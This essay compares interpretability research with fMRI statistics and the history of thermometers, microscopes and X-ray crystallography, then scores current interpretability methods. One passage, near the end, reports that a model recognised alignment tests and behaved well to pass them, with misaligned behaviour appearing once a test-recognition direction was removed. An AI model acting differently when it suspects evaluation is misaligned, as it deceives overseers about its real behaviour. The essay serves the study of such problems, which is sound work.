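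Patching should be the most independent of the three because it tests the effect on the model's output. It is much less independent when researchers patch along a direction they found with a probe on the same prompts. A biologist can see Hacking's needle enter the right part of the cell, but someone who patches a direction may see only that the output changed. Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can activate a pathway the model wasn't using.

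The curve detectors in *Zoom In* are a good example of what independent evidence looks like. These are neurons in InceptionV1 that seem to respond to curves at a particular angle. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments for this reading:

1. Images that a program optimises to activate the neuron contain curves.
2. So do the photographs that activate it most.
3. Artificial curves at the right angle activate it, while straight lines and sharp corners do not do so strongly.
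4. When they rotate a curve, the neuron's activation fades and that of the detector for the next angle rises.
5. The weights coming into the neuron can be read as a procedure for detecting curves.
6. Later neurons that use it detect things with curves, such as circles and spirals.
7. When the researchers set all the weights by hand to follow this procedure, the result behaved much like the original.

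The first four arguments depend on images, and the others depend on the weights. A misleading set of photographs could affect the second argument, but it wouldn't explain why the weights form a curve. The seventh resembles the argument from the grid, because the researchers built the detector and knew how it worked. Together the arguments are strong evidence, although Olah and colleagues acknowledge that the neurons might occasionally respond to something else. They also found that some of these tests take much more work for complex features, such as dog heads.

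The same essay shows how two methods can agree without settling a label. For the cat and car neuron, the photographs showed cats and cars, and the optimised images showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so the methods agreed. Olah and colleagues concluded that the neuron doesn't respond to any shared feature, but Cammarata now sees a V shape in both. The agreement couldn't rule out either reading, because the same people had to decide what both sets of images had in common. As with the dense bodies, it showed only that there was something to explain.

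### What went wrong with functional MRI

In 2009, Bennett, Baird and colleagues scanned a dead Atlantic salmon while showing it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asking it what the people were feeling. *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* reports an 81 cubic millimetre cluster of active voxels in the fish's brain cavity and a smaller cluster in its spinal column. The researchers used a threshold of p < 0.001 and required at least three voxels per cluster, but did not correct for the number of tests. When they applied either of two standard corrections, no active voxels remained, even after they relaxed the permitted error rate from 5% to 25%.

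A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels. At a threshold of 0.001, chance alone should produce about 130 false positives (130,000 × 0.001). Many researchers tried to avoid these by ignoring small clusters, but Bennett and colleagues cite a simulation in which a threshold of 0.005 and a minimum cluster size of ten voxels produced significant clusters in pure noise almost every time.

Researchers often skipped the correction. In the five journals that Bennett and colleagues checked for 2008, 347 of 490 studies (71%) used it. At one conference poster session, only nine of 42 researchers did. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a later count in which 41% of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012 reported no formal correction. The surveys covered different samples, so the differences between their figures don't mean that practice got worse.

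Bennett and colleagues also warn against selecting voxels and measuring their effect with the same data. If researchers pick the voxels that correlate best with a personality trait and then report the correlation for those voxels, the result will be too high. The same error can easily occur with sparse autoencoders. With 100 prompts and 10,000 independent latents that have nothing to do with a label, the best latent will typically show a correlation of about 0.4. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the latent on one set of prompts and measuring its correlation on another.

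The major software packages already offered corrections in 2009, so the salmon study mainly reflected badly on researchers who didn't use them. It didn't show whether the corrections worked. *Cluster failure* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2016) tested them on scans of 499 healthy people resting in the scanner. These people had no task to do, so their brain activity should not have followed the timing of an invented one. The researchers ran 3 million group analyses with invented tasks and counted how often the standard packages reported an effect.

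The fMRI packages should have reported a false positive in 5% of analyses. Methods that test each voxel separately did so less often, which means they probably miss some real effects. Methods that test clusters of neighbouring voxels did so too often. These methods rely on large clusters being unlikely to appear by chance, but neighbouring voxels have similar noise. If that similarity extends further than a method assumes, large clusters will appear by chance more often than the method allows for. Eklund and colleagues considered this spatial correlation the main cause of the excess false positives. By then fMRI was 25 years old, and nobody had validated its most common statistical methods on real data.

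Headlines soon suggested that 40,000 studies were invalid. According to Discover's *Cluster Failure*, Nichols later explained that this was the total number of fMRI studies, and that he and his colleagues had not meant that all of them were wrong. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) pointed out in a commentary that the error rates depend heavily on the resolution to which researchers resample the scans, which the original paper had not discussed. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) responded to several criticisms with further analyses.

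Even analysts who use valid statistics can reach different conclusions from the same data. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making decisions about risk. They asked the teams to test the same nine yes-or-no hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions. No two teams analysed the data in the same way, and their choices substantially affected their conclusions. *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, by Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025), describes the root causes of this variability as an open question and provides the results of 24 typical analyses of scans from 1,080 people to help others study it.

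Interpretability has a similar problem. Li and Subramani found that changing the method altered a circuit more than changing the task did. A study with many teams would be much easier to run on a language model, because every team could make its own measurements on an identical copy.

### From an active region to a state of mind

Suppose experiments show that a certain brain region becomes active when people are afraid. Someone who then sees the region become active during a different task and concludes that the participants were afraid is making a reverse inference. This is a fallacy unless the region is active only, or at least mainly, during fear. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, citing a 2006 paper by Russell Poldrack, lists reverse inference among the central problems of fMRI because a single brain system can be involved in more than one mental function.

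For example, a region might be active in 80% of experiments that cause fear and 40% of those that don't. If 20% of all experiments cause fear, the probability that an experiment caused fear, given that the region was active, is

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.16 / 0.48 = 1/3.

The activity is some evidence of fear, since it raises the probability from 20% to 33%, but fear remains the less likely explanation.

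Researchers can make the same mistake with a latent labelled "deception". They may have chosen the label because the latent is active on texts in which people lie. If it is also active when a model summarises a spy novel or warns a user about a scam, its activity during an ordinary answer doesn't show that the model is lying. A report that a "deception feature" was active is therefore weak evidence unless it includes how often the latent is active without any deception. Researchers can measure this rate much better than neuroscientists can, by running the model on millions of texts and counting such cases, and can then use it in the calculation above.

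### Where networks are easier to study, and where they are harder

| | Brain under fMRI | Artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Access | An indirect signal for each voxel, every few seconds | Every activation, exactly |
| Repetition | People move, tire and remember the last attempt | The same calculation can run again from the same starting point |
| Intervention | Ethics and anatomy set narrow limits | Researchers can change any activation or weight |
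| Null data | Scans of resting people, or of a salmon | Networks with random weights, as many as the budget allows |
| What the signal means | Fairly well understood in terms of blood flow and oxygen | No settled theory of what a latent or a probe's direction corresponds to |
| Parts | Neurons and many anatomical regions | Neurons, directions, latents and circuits all have supporters |
| Object of study | Changes very little between studies | Developers replace it with each release |

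Networks have the advantage in the first four rows, and two of those advantages would have prevented much of the trouble with fMRI. Exact repetition lets teams that disagree find the step where their results diverge. Null data is easy to produce, so researchers can test a statistical method before anyone relies on it, rather than 25 years later, as happened with fMRI.

Better access doesn't guarantee understanding, though, as the microprocessor study showed. The Transmitter's *Trading places* argues that interpretability researchers who borrow neuroscience's tools will also run into its problems. In the worst case, the number of interventions needed to understand a circuit completely grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Even GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads have 2¹⁴⁴ (about 2 × 10⁴³) possible subsets, so being able to switch off any combination isn't much use without a good idea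 of which ones to try.

The lack of a settled theory may matter less than it seems. Hacking argues that people need theory to build a microscope, but not to use one. His example is a set of pictures of ring-shaped molecules from a field emission microscope. Researchers first thought the pictures showed something like shadows and later learned that they came from diffraction, but they trusted them throughout. Perhaps researchers could also trust sparse autoencoders before they fully understand them. But chemists had proposed such rings in 1865, long before anyone took the pictures. A latent usually has no comparable support from outside interpretability, so researchers have less other evidence for it if the theory behind it is wrong.

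Findings are hard to accumulate when researchers disagree about what a network's parts are. The blog post *Neural networks and the human body* points out that membranes separate many of the body's organs, so anatomists had an obvious place to begin. Networks have layers, but developers chose those, and a layer needn't correspond to any one function. If one team reports on neurons and another on latents, their results can be difficult even to compare.

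The difference in the last row probably weakens the comparison most. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that if similar features form in every network, researchers can build up a catalogue that remains useful, but if not, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". They had found curve detectors in four different vision models, but called their evidence anecdotal. Curves are also among the simplest things a vision model detects, so they are weak evidence about complex features in language models. Methods carry over to new models more easily than findings, just as a microscope works on a newly discovered species. But a method's error rates may differ on a new model, so researchers have to measure them again.

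### What the comparisons can support

The strongest argument for the microscope comparison is that it protects early work from misplaced criticism. The discovery of cells was qualitative, and nobody had a benchmark for it. Schwann's mistake about how cells form didn't invalidate his correct claims. Critics therefore can't dismiss a finding about a network just because it comes from careful observation or because the theory around it is still speculative. Researchers can also use Hacking's account to address their doubts by intervening, finding a method with different weaknesses, and testing the instrument on something they built.

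The comparison doesn't show that interpretability will succeed as microscopy did, because people choose the microscope as an example knowing that it worked. Successes and failures can look much alike in their early stages. The same blog post also compares interpretability with the ancient theory that health depends on a balance of four bodily fluids, which seemed reasonable to doctors for centuries and was wrong.

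The lessons from fMRI are more dependable because they don't require networks to resemble brains. Running 100,000 tests produces false positives whatever the tests measure, and reverse inference is an error in probabilistic reasoning. Anyone who accepts these criticisms of fMRI should hold studies that search thousands of latents to the same standards.

The use of MRI in hospitals is a good standard for model scans. Doctors can learn how often MRI scans are wrong by comparing them with what surgeons find and how patients fare afterwards. Until developers have comparable figures for models whose problems arose in ordinary training, "MRI for AI" describes a goal, and a clean model scan doesn't justify the confidence a doctor would place in a clean MRI.

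The comparison with brain scanners is misleading about repeated scanning. Repeated scans don't change how a tumour looks, but if developers keep adjusting a model's training until the scan looks clean, they may end up with a model whose problems the scan can't detect. Amodei recognises this and compares interpretability to a hidden test set. He advises developers to be very hesitant about training production models on interpretability outputs, and to limit how often they use interpretability results to change a single model's training.

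## How earlier scientific instruments came to be trusted

The thermometer, the light microscope, the electron microscope and X-ray crystallography all produced readings before anyone could check them against a known answer. An instrument counts as trusted here once specialists who didn't build it use its readings as evidence without having to defend the instrument first. Thermometers and light microscopes took about two centuries to reach that point, and electron microscopes took about 25 years. X-ray crystallography took a few years for simple crystals and nearly fifty for proteins.

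### Thermometers without a true temperature

Around 1593 Galileo built a thermoscope, which shows that something has become warmer or colder but has no scale. Around 1610 the physician Santorio Santorio added a scale and began to measure fevers. *Activation and Alignment* (Sticker, 2026) says that everything needed to build a thermometer had existed for more than 1,500 years, so a lack of materials doesn't explain the wait.

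To put meaningful numbers on a thermometer's scale, a maker needs fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman marked his thermometers by his own private standards. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on the philosopher Hasok Chang's 2004 book of the same name, lists 22 proposed fixed points from about 1600 to 1771. They include the first night frost, melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the hottest water in which a person can bear to hold a hand still. Some of these are obviously poor choices, but it is hard to see how anyone could know that a cellar stays at one temperature without already having a thermometer.

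Chang argues that people started with an imperfect standard and used it to build a better one, a process he calls epistemic iteration. People can feel large differences in temperature, so a thermoscope that rises when things feel hotter deserves some trust. People can then use it to correct their sense of touch. Suppose someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water. The water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second, but the thermoscope stands at the same height wherever it is placed in the water, and people trust it over their hands. They can then check whether it always stands at the same height when ice melts, and base numerical thermometers on events that pass this test.

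Water does not always boil at the same temperature. According to *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026), the Royal Society appointed a committee on thermometers in 1776, when even the best ones differed by several degrees Fahrenheit in their readings for boiling water. Air pressure explained part of the difference, so the committee recommended a standard pressure. But the Genevan naturalist Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air, and this water reached 112.2 °C before it boiled explosively. In 1812 the chemist Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that ordinary water boiled at 101.2 °C in a glass vessel and 100.0 °C in a metal one. By 1869 an experimenter had heated liquid water to 200 °C.

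Scientists kept the boiling point as a standard by changing how they measured it. Henry Cavendish recommended putting the thermometer in the steam rather than in the water. De Luc objected that steam could hardly be steadier than the water it came from, but in 1842 François Marcet heated water to over 105 °C and found that its steam was only a few tenths of a degree above 100. Around 1880 John Aitken showed that steam can cool below its usual condensing temperature if the air contains no dust. People had therefore relied on the steam point for a century without knowing that it was steady partly because ordinary air is dusty.

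Thermometers calibrated at the same two fixed points can disagree at temperatures between them. When a mercury thermometer reads 50 °C, an alcohol thermometer reads 44 °C and a water thermometer 26 °C. Choosing among them requires knowing how each liquid expands with temperature, and measuring that requires a correct thermometer.

De Luc tried to avoid this circularity by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water and assuming that the mixture had the middle temperature. A correct thermometer would then read 40 on his 80-degree scale. Of the liquids he tested, mercury came closest, with 38.6, while alcohol gave 33.7. But his assumption holds only if water needs the same amount of heat for every degree. John Dalton objected that nobody had established this, and checking it would again have required a correct thermometer.

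The French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without knowing the true temperature. If thermometers of the same type give different readings in the same place, they can't all be right. The NYU slides reproduce comparisons he published in 1847 of mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass.

| Air thermometer (°C) | Mercury in crystal glass | Mercury in ordinary glass | Difference |
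|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 | 1.55 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 | 4.64 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | 6.50 |

Two mercury thermometers agreed at 100 °C because it was one of their fixed points, but their readings diverged as the temperature rose further. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 °C of each other up to about 340 °C. Regnault concluded that only air thermometers were fit for measuring temperatures above 100 °C.

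Regnault's test assumes only one thing about heat, that a place can't have two temperatures at once. But it measures reliability, so it could rule out mercury at high temperatures without showing that air was correct. A thermometer filled with a different gas read almost 3 °C lower than the air thermometer at about 320 °C. Two types of thermometer could also pass the test perfectly and still disagree. As Granados Mateo points out, Regnault had no final proof and had to judge when the agreement was good enough. Stronger support came later, when William Thomson (Lord Kelvin) used the theory of heat engines to define a temperature scale and worked with James Joule to connect it to real gases.

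Thermometers were least dependable in conditions where nobody had compared them with other instruments. In the 1730s or early 1740s, the explorer Johann Gmelin recorded −120 °F (−84 °C) in Siberia and thought that his thermometer, unlike human senses, couldn't be wrong. But the mercury had frozen, at about −40 °C, and shrunk, which made the reading too low. In 1837, Claude Pouillet addressed this problem by using several instruments together. He checked a thermocouple, which measures temperature through an electric current between two metals, against an air thermometer, then used it to measure the freezing point of mercury as −40.5 °C. Six alcohol thermometers agreed to within half a degree.

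In 1782, the potter Josiah Wedgwood proposed measuring the heat of furnaces by how much small pieces of clay shrank. He used the expansion of silver to connect his scale to Fahrenheit's, and concluded that one of his degrees equalled 130 of Fahrenheit's. This put the melting point of silver at 4,717 °F, when it is actually 1,763 °F. His critics used melting ice, expanding platinum and other methods. According to the NYU slides, Chang considers each of these methods to have been as poorly established at the time as Wedgwood's. Their main advantage was that their results agreed.

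### Two centuries of blurred lenses

The compound microscope, which has at least two lenses, existed by about 1620. Robert Hooke published his drawings of the cells in cork in 1665, and in the 1670s the Dutch draper Antonie van Leeuwenhoek reported tiny living things in water, some of them bacteria. Hooke saw them too in 1677, but few others could match Leeuwenhoek's results. Leeuwenhoek used a single lens and made a new one for each specimen. In *Microscopes*, Hacking suspects that Leeuwenhoek's real secret was how he lit the specimen, which he never taught to the public.

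Progress then slowed for more than a century, largely because of two defects in the lenses. Grinding naturally produces a spherical surface, which focuses light passing through the edge of the lens at a different distance from light passing near the centre, so a point on the specimen appears as a smear (spherical aberration). Glass also bends blue light more than red, so a sharp red image is surrounded by a blue blur, or the reverse (chromatic aberration). Opticians understood both defects, but Newton had written that lenses without colour errors were impossible, which discouraged people from trying to make them.

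Observers using such instruments disagreed about what they saw. Several reported that animal tissue consists of small globules. These were artefacts, but the argument about them continued into the 1860s. In 1800 the anatomist Xavier Bichat, who founded the study of tissues, refused to have a microscope in his laboratory because each observer saw something different in the blur. Hacking thinks the ban was perfectly sensible at the time.

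Combining two kinds of glass that bend light differently can largely cancel a lens's colour errors. John Dollond patented such achromatic lenses in 1758 and sold them for telescopes, but the tiny, strongly curved lenses of a microscope were much harder to correct. In 1827 Joseph Jackson Lister and Thomas Hodgkin used one of Lister's improved microscopes to look for the globules in muscle and other tissues, and found none. Around 1830 Lister worked out how to space several achromatic lenses so that their spherical errors cancelled as well. Matthias Schleiden argued in 1838 that plants consist of cells, and Theodor Schwann extended this to animals a year later.

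The 1830s are therefore a reasonable date for trusted use, but Hacking would put it later. He describes a graph of the resolving power of surviving microscopes, with a peak around 1660, a slow rise after it and a great leap around 1870. He also says microscopes revealed few truly memorable facts before 1860, which seems to undervalue the cell theory. But the study of bacteria and of much of the inside of cells did depend on the later improvements. Most living material is transparent, and Hacking credits the advances after 1860 more to new aniline dyes, which made it visible, than to better optics.

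A correct theory of the microscope came last, in 1873, when Ernst Abbe explained that a microscope can separate fine parallel lines only if it collects some of the light that the lines bend sideways (diffraction) as well as the light that passes straight through. Closer lines bend the light more, so very fine detail is lost however strongly the microscope magnifies. Abbe's theory helped Carl Zeiss's firm build better microscopes, but many microscopists resisted it for decades. In 1910 the best English makers, who worked mostly by trial and error, could still match or beat Zeiss.

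### The mesosome

Electrons have much shorter wavelengths than light, so a microscope that uses them can separate much finer details. Max Knoll and Ernst Ruska built the first electron microscope in 1931. According to Hacking, it seemed unlikely to work, because people had theoretical reasons to expect the beam to burn the specimen almost at once.

Biologists first used the electron microscope to look at outer surfaces. They coated specimens with a thin layer of metal and saw viruses and the thin threads that bacteria use to swim. To look inside a cell, they had to fix its contents in place with a chemical, remove the water, embed the cell in a hard material and cut it into extremely thin slices. *Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'* (Nanninga, 2023) describes an improved fixation and embedding procedure from 1958 as a breakthrough in the study of bacteria, because it let different laboratories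 get reproducible pictures of the cells' interior.

One structure in these pictures was a folded, bag-like membrane. George Chapman and James Hillier described it in 1953, and Philip Fitz-James named it the mesosome in 1960. In 1961 Woutera van Iterson proposed that it was the bacterial counterpart of the mitochondrion, the part of an animal or plant cell that supplies most of its energy. Others thought it helped separate the two copies of the DNA when a bacterium divides. Pictures often showed mesosomes touching the DNA, which fitted a prominent 1963 theory that DNA is attached to the cell membrane.

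Around 1967 Nanninga, who worked in van Iterson's laboratory, began to study the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* by freeze-fracture, which needs no chemical fixation. A researcher freezes the cells, breaks them open in a vacuum, coats the broken surface with metal and looks at the metal copy. Nanninga found no mesosomes in the unfixed cells. When he fixed some cells with osmium tetroxide, the usual fixative, before freezing them, mesosomes appeared.

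Nanninga used the same method on fixed and unfixed cells, so he changed only the step he suspected. This was a much stronger test than comparing his pictures with other people's slices, because a slice and a fractured surface differ in many ways, any of which could make a membrane visible or hide it.

Freeze-fracture also needed validation. Its developers had shown that frozen yeast could start growing again after thawing, so the freezing did not destroy the cells. But they wrongly thought that the fracture ran along the outside of a membrane. Daniel Branton argued in 1966 that it split the membrane down the middle. Nanninga tested this by making metal copies of both halves of a broken bacterium. To match the two halves for the first time, he laid out about 20 square metres of photographs on the library floor. His results supported Branton.

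Nanninga published his doubts about the mesosome from 1969 onwards, and met disbelief and sometimes open hostility at conferences. In his 1971 paper he softened his conclusion to a call for care. In 1976 other researchers varied the chemical treatment in more detail and found that the structure changed with it. According to *Mesosomes and Scientific Methodology* (Hudson, 2003), microbiologists withdrew the discovery in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The discovery had stood for about 25 years, around ten of them after Nanninga's first paper against it.

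The mesosome case is awkward for Hacking's argument that we can trust what several different instruments agree on. The historian Nicolas Rasmussen pointed out that for 15 years electron microscopists had treated images from various preparation techniques as support for the mesosome. He concluded that agreement between techniques had failed as a test of what is real. Culp (1994) defended such agreement against him in *Defending Robustness*. The defence seems right to the extent that the techniques shared a step. If chemical fixation creates the folds, they will appear however the fixed cells are cut and stained, just as a probe and a patching experiment can both be wrong because of the same badly chosen prompts. But scientists could not easily have known in 1960 which shared step mattered.

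Expectations may also have contributed. *The Bacterial Nucleoid*, a recollection by a colleague of Nanninga's, describes how van Iterson took threads of DNA that seemed to run towards the membrane as confirmation of the 1963 theory. Nanninga, who was looking at similar pictures in the same laboratory, was sceptical.

The evidence that mesosomes are artefacts in *B. subtilis* does not rule out similar folds in other bacteria. Afonso, Botting and colleagues (2026), in *Ultrastructure Analysis by Cryo-Electron Tomography Revealed Mesosomes in the Gram-negative Delftia acidovorans*, froze cells of a very different bacterium and reconstructed them in three dimensions. About 35% of the cells had folds that resembled mesosomes, in independent cultures of both strains they studied. The cells were not chemically fixed, so fixation is very unlikely to have caused the folds. But the researchers also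 moved the cells from a growth plate into a salt solution before freezing them, and did not test whether this affected the folds. Their suggestion that the folds help the bacterium take up nutrients is also untested. These results do not change the conclusion about *B. subtilis*, whose mesosomes Nanninga could produce or avoid by adding or leaving out one chemical.

### From table salt to proteins

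In 1912 Max von Laue and two colleagues sent X-rays through a crystal and recorded a pattern of spots. A crystal repeats the same arrangement of atoms in regular layers, and waves reflected from neighbouring layers reinforce each other only at certain angles. If d is the distance between layers, λ the wavelength and θ the angle between the beam and the layers, reinforcement requires

nλ = 2d sin θ,

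where n is a whole number. William Lawrence Bragg derived this rule within months. In 1913 he and his father used it to work out the structures of table salt, diamond and several other crystals.

They had to calibrate the method without a known answer, because both the distance and the wavelength in the rule were unknown. They used salt, whose pattern of spots and crystal symmetry suggested that sodium and chlorine atoms alternate on a cubic grid. A cubic centimetre of salt weighs about 2.16 grams and, by the modern count, contains 4.46 × 10²² atoms. Each atom occupies 2.24 × 10⁻²³ cubic centimetres, a cube with sides of 0.282 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). The rule gives the wavelength from this distance and a measured angle, and X-rays of that wavelength can then be used to measure other crystals.

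Early measurements of X-ray wavelengths used crystals, and depended on having the right structure for salt and the right number of atoms in a gram. Diamond supported the general approach, because each carbon atom turned out to have four neighbours at the corners of a tetrahedron, an arrangement that chemists had proposed in 1874 for different reasons. Around 1930 physicists measured the wavelengths independently, using ruled gratings with known distances between the lines. The results were about 0.2% higher than those based on crystals. The main error was in the accepted charge of the electron, which physicists had used to calculate the number of atoms in a gram. Comparing the two sets of measurements eventually helped them correct the value for the charge.

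Proteins took much longer, even though the physics was the same. John Desmond Bernal and Dorothy Crowfoot (later Hodgkin) obtained the first detailed X-ray pattern of a protein crystal in 1934 but could not work out the structure from it. The pattern shows how strong each reflected wave is, but not how the waves line up with one another (their phases). To see why this matters, compare

cos x + cos 2x and cos x − cos 2x.

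Both sums contain the same two waves at the same strengths and differ only in the alignment of one wave. The first sum has its highest peak at x = 0, where the second has a dip between two peaks, so someone who knows only the strengths can't tell whether there is an atom in the middle or one on either side.

This hardly matters for salt, which has so few possible arrangements that a researcher can calculate the pattern for each and compare it with the photograph. But myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle, has more than a thousand atoms even without counting hydrogen. Around 1953 Max Perutz showed how to recover the phases of a protein's reflections by attaching heavy atoms, such as mercury, without disturbing the rest of the crystal, and measuring how the pattern changed. John Kendrew and his colleagues used this method, with electronic computers for the calculations, to produce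 a rough model of myoglobin in 1958 and a much more detailed one in 1960. The detailed model contained a spiral that Linus Pauling and others had predicted in 1951 from the chemistry of smaller molecules, which was good evidence that the method worked.

### The delays compared

| Instrument | First device or result | Broadly trusted use | Delay | What closed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer | About 1593 | 1770s for everyday temperatures, late 1840s for high ones | About 180 to 255 years | Dependable fixed points, then comparisons between instruments of the same type |
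| Light microscope | By about 1620 | 1830s for cells, 1870s for much finer detail | About 210 to 250 years | Corrected lenses, then dyes |
| Electron microscope | 1931 | Mid-1950s for the inside of cells | About 25 years | Better ways to fix and slice cells |
| X-ray crystallography, simple crystals | 1912 | Within a few years | A few years | Simple structures and familiar wave physics |
| X-ray crystallography, proteins | 1912 (first detailed protein pattern in 1934) | About 1960 | About 48 years (26 from 1934) | Heavy atoms to recover the phases, and computers |

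These differences may arise because scientists trust an instrument sooner if they already understand how it works. The dates appear to fit. Physicists had a good theory of electron waves before 1931, and by 1912 they had understood for about a century how light waves reinforce and cancel each other, although they were still debating whether X-rays were waves. Scientists had no such theory for the two instruments that were slow to gain trust. *Measurement and Measurement Theory* notes that Galileo and Fahrenheit measured temperature long before physicists firmly established the conservation of energy, after 1850.

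But theory can't have been necessary for trust. Biologists accepted the cell theory more than thirty years before Abbe explained the microscope, and the Royal Society had a workable boiling point a century before Aitken's work on dust. Theory wasn't sufficient either. The physics of electron beams was sound throughout the mesosome episode, but the chemistry of the specimen produced the error. Crystallographers used the same theory for salt and for proteins, yet they took a year to work out the structure of salt and almost fifty to work out that of a protein. The two fast instruments also arrived in the twentieth century, when there were far more scientists, laboratories and manufacturers, and this alone could explain much of their speed.

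Another possible explanation is the supply of simple objects with known answers, which better accounts for differences within each instrument's history. Crystallographers could start with salt and diamond, whose few possible structures they could check against chemistry, but they had nothing comparable for a whole protein. Electron microscopists could compare large structures with what the light microscope showed, but the mesosome's fine folds were too small for the light microscope to show. Gmelin's frozen mercury and Wedgwood's clay gave wrong readings at temperatures that had no established fixed points.

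This explanation fits the light microscope poorly. Anyone could look at a hair or a coarse piece of cloth at low magnification and compare the image with what they saw by eye. From 1845 microscopists could also buy Friedrich Nobert's glass plates, which had lines ruled at known distances, but corrected lenses already existed by then. Opticians had long known that their lenses blurred and coloured the image. They lacked a way to fix this, and an object with a known answer can reveal an error without showing how to remove it. Similarly, protein crystallographers knew for decades that they were missing the phases.

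The availability of known answers therefore seems to explain where errors went unnoticed, and the length of the delay often depended on a specific technical obstacle. Neither explains the 1,500 years in which people could have built a thermometer but didn't. Sticker attributes this to a lack of people who found imprecise answers intolerable, but his evidence is mainly a comparison of a few people, such as Galileo and Santorio, who differed in many other ways.

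### Why these dates are a poor forecast

All four instruments eventually succeeded, so they can't show how often a promising method fails. Wedgwood's clay pieces are a reminder that some do.

The delays also depend on what counts as trust. For the light microscope, counting from 1620, the delay is 57 years if trust began with Hooke's confirmation of Leeuwenhoek's bacteria, 219 if it began with the cell theory, and 253 if it began with Abbe's explanation. The electron microscope was in wide use while biologists still believed in mesosomes, so people can trust an instrument well before they are justified in trusting a particular finding made with it.

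Four cases would be too few even without these problems. In a random sample of five instruments that became trusted, the fifth one drawn would have a 2 in 5 chance of a delay outside the range of the first four. These four aren't a random sample, and their delays already range from a few years to two and a half centuries.

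## How fast interpretability methods have matured

Outside specialists came to rely on thermometers and microscopes without having to defend them first. No interpretability method has reached that point for claims about how a language model works, so we can't yet measure how long these methods take to earn trust. We can only judge how far they have come, and five marks help with this:

1. **Known error rates.** Researchers have measured how often the method is wrong on networks like the one under study.
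2. **An agreed null control.** Researchers routinely run the same comparison on something with nothing to find.
3. **Reproduction.** Other groups reach the same finding about the same network.
4. **Tests on known mechanisms.** The method gives the right answer when researchers already know it.
5. **A record in decisions.** People have acted on the method's results, and later evidence shows how often the results were right.

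### How the methods score

| | Error rates | Null control | Reproduction | Known mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | Partly: on small networks built for testing | Yes: scrambled weights | Partly: whether a method passes can depend on the images | Partly: accurate on weighted sums, worse when inputs cancel out |
| Probes | Yes, for reading a labelled property from new text | Partly: several are in use, and researchers dispute which is best | Partly: sentiment is readable in many models, but erasing its direction has varying effects | Partly: they located planted disturbances better than chance |
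| Neuron labels | Partly: the rates depend heavily on the text and the scoring rule | No | No: experts disagree about the same neurons | Partly: the best agent scored 0.59 out of 1 on components of small known networks |
| Circuits | Partly: on very small networks | Partly: random components, which can't show that a circuit is specific to its task | Partly: other groups confirmed parts of the indirect-object circuit but found important components outside it | Partly: the best methods do well on very small networks |
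| SAEs | Partly: on artificial data | Partly: random and partly frozen versions, not yet routine | No: even two training runs share only about 30% of their features | Partly: they recover common features and miss many rare ones |

Probes do best, mainly because researchers can use them for the modest claim that a property is readable. They would do worse as evidence that the model uses the property. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called himself a big convert to probes, which he considers boring but effective.

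None of the five methods has the last mark, a record of being right when used to make decisions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the closest cases, which involves a simpler technique, steering. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and found misaligned behaviour in 0% of cases. But the model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction for recognising tests from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

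This result changed what the auditors believed about a model that was about to go on sale. But nobody can say whether 8% was right, because nobody knows how often the model would have misbehaved if it had not suspected a test. Changing the activations could also have caused some of the bad behaviour. Nanda, Engels and colleagues call ruling out such side effects a core difficulty of this work.

Interpretability has a better record in designing models. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives several examples. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find an image classifier that beat its competitors. The discovery of induction heads, attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, later led to improvements in an alternative to the transformer. Such successes are easy to confirm because the new model scores higher. However, a wrong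 explanation can also inspire a good design, so these successes are better evidence that interpretability is useful than that its findings are accurate.

### From proposal to first serious check

We can also ask how long each method was in use before someone ran a test that could have exposed a basic flaw, such as trying it on a random network or on a problem with a known answer. Most of the starting dates below come from the history by Barez and colleagues.

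| Method | Proposed | Serious check | Interval | With other defensible dates | What the check changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 2013 | 2018: random weights | 5 years | 4 to 5 | Researchers began to reject maps that don't depend on the weights |
| Probes | 2015 | 2019: random labels and an untrained network | 4 years | 2 to 4 | High accuracy alone was no longer enough |
| Neuron labels | 2015 | 2021: several collections of text | 6 years | 0 to 10 | A neuron's top examples from one collection lost much of their value as evidence |
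| Circuits | 2020 | 2024: networks with known circuits | 4 years | 1 to 32 | Researchers could score search methods against an answer key |
| SAEs | 2023 | 2025: random weights | 2 years | 0 to 29 | Good automated label scores stopped counting as evidence of learned features |

The average interval is 4.2 years, but it falls to 1.4 years if we use the shortest defensible interval for every method and rises to 16 years if we use the longest. The choice of dates therefore matters more than any difference between the methods.

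Much of the uncertainty is about when a method began. Researchers were extracting simple mechanisms from recurrent neural networks in 1992, long before anyone called them circuits. SAEs build on 1996 work on sparse coding. If we count from the first SAEs trained on language models instead, the interval before a comparison with a random network could even be zero, because Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* included a small one in 2023.

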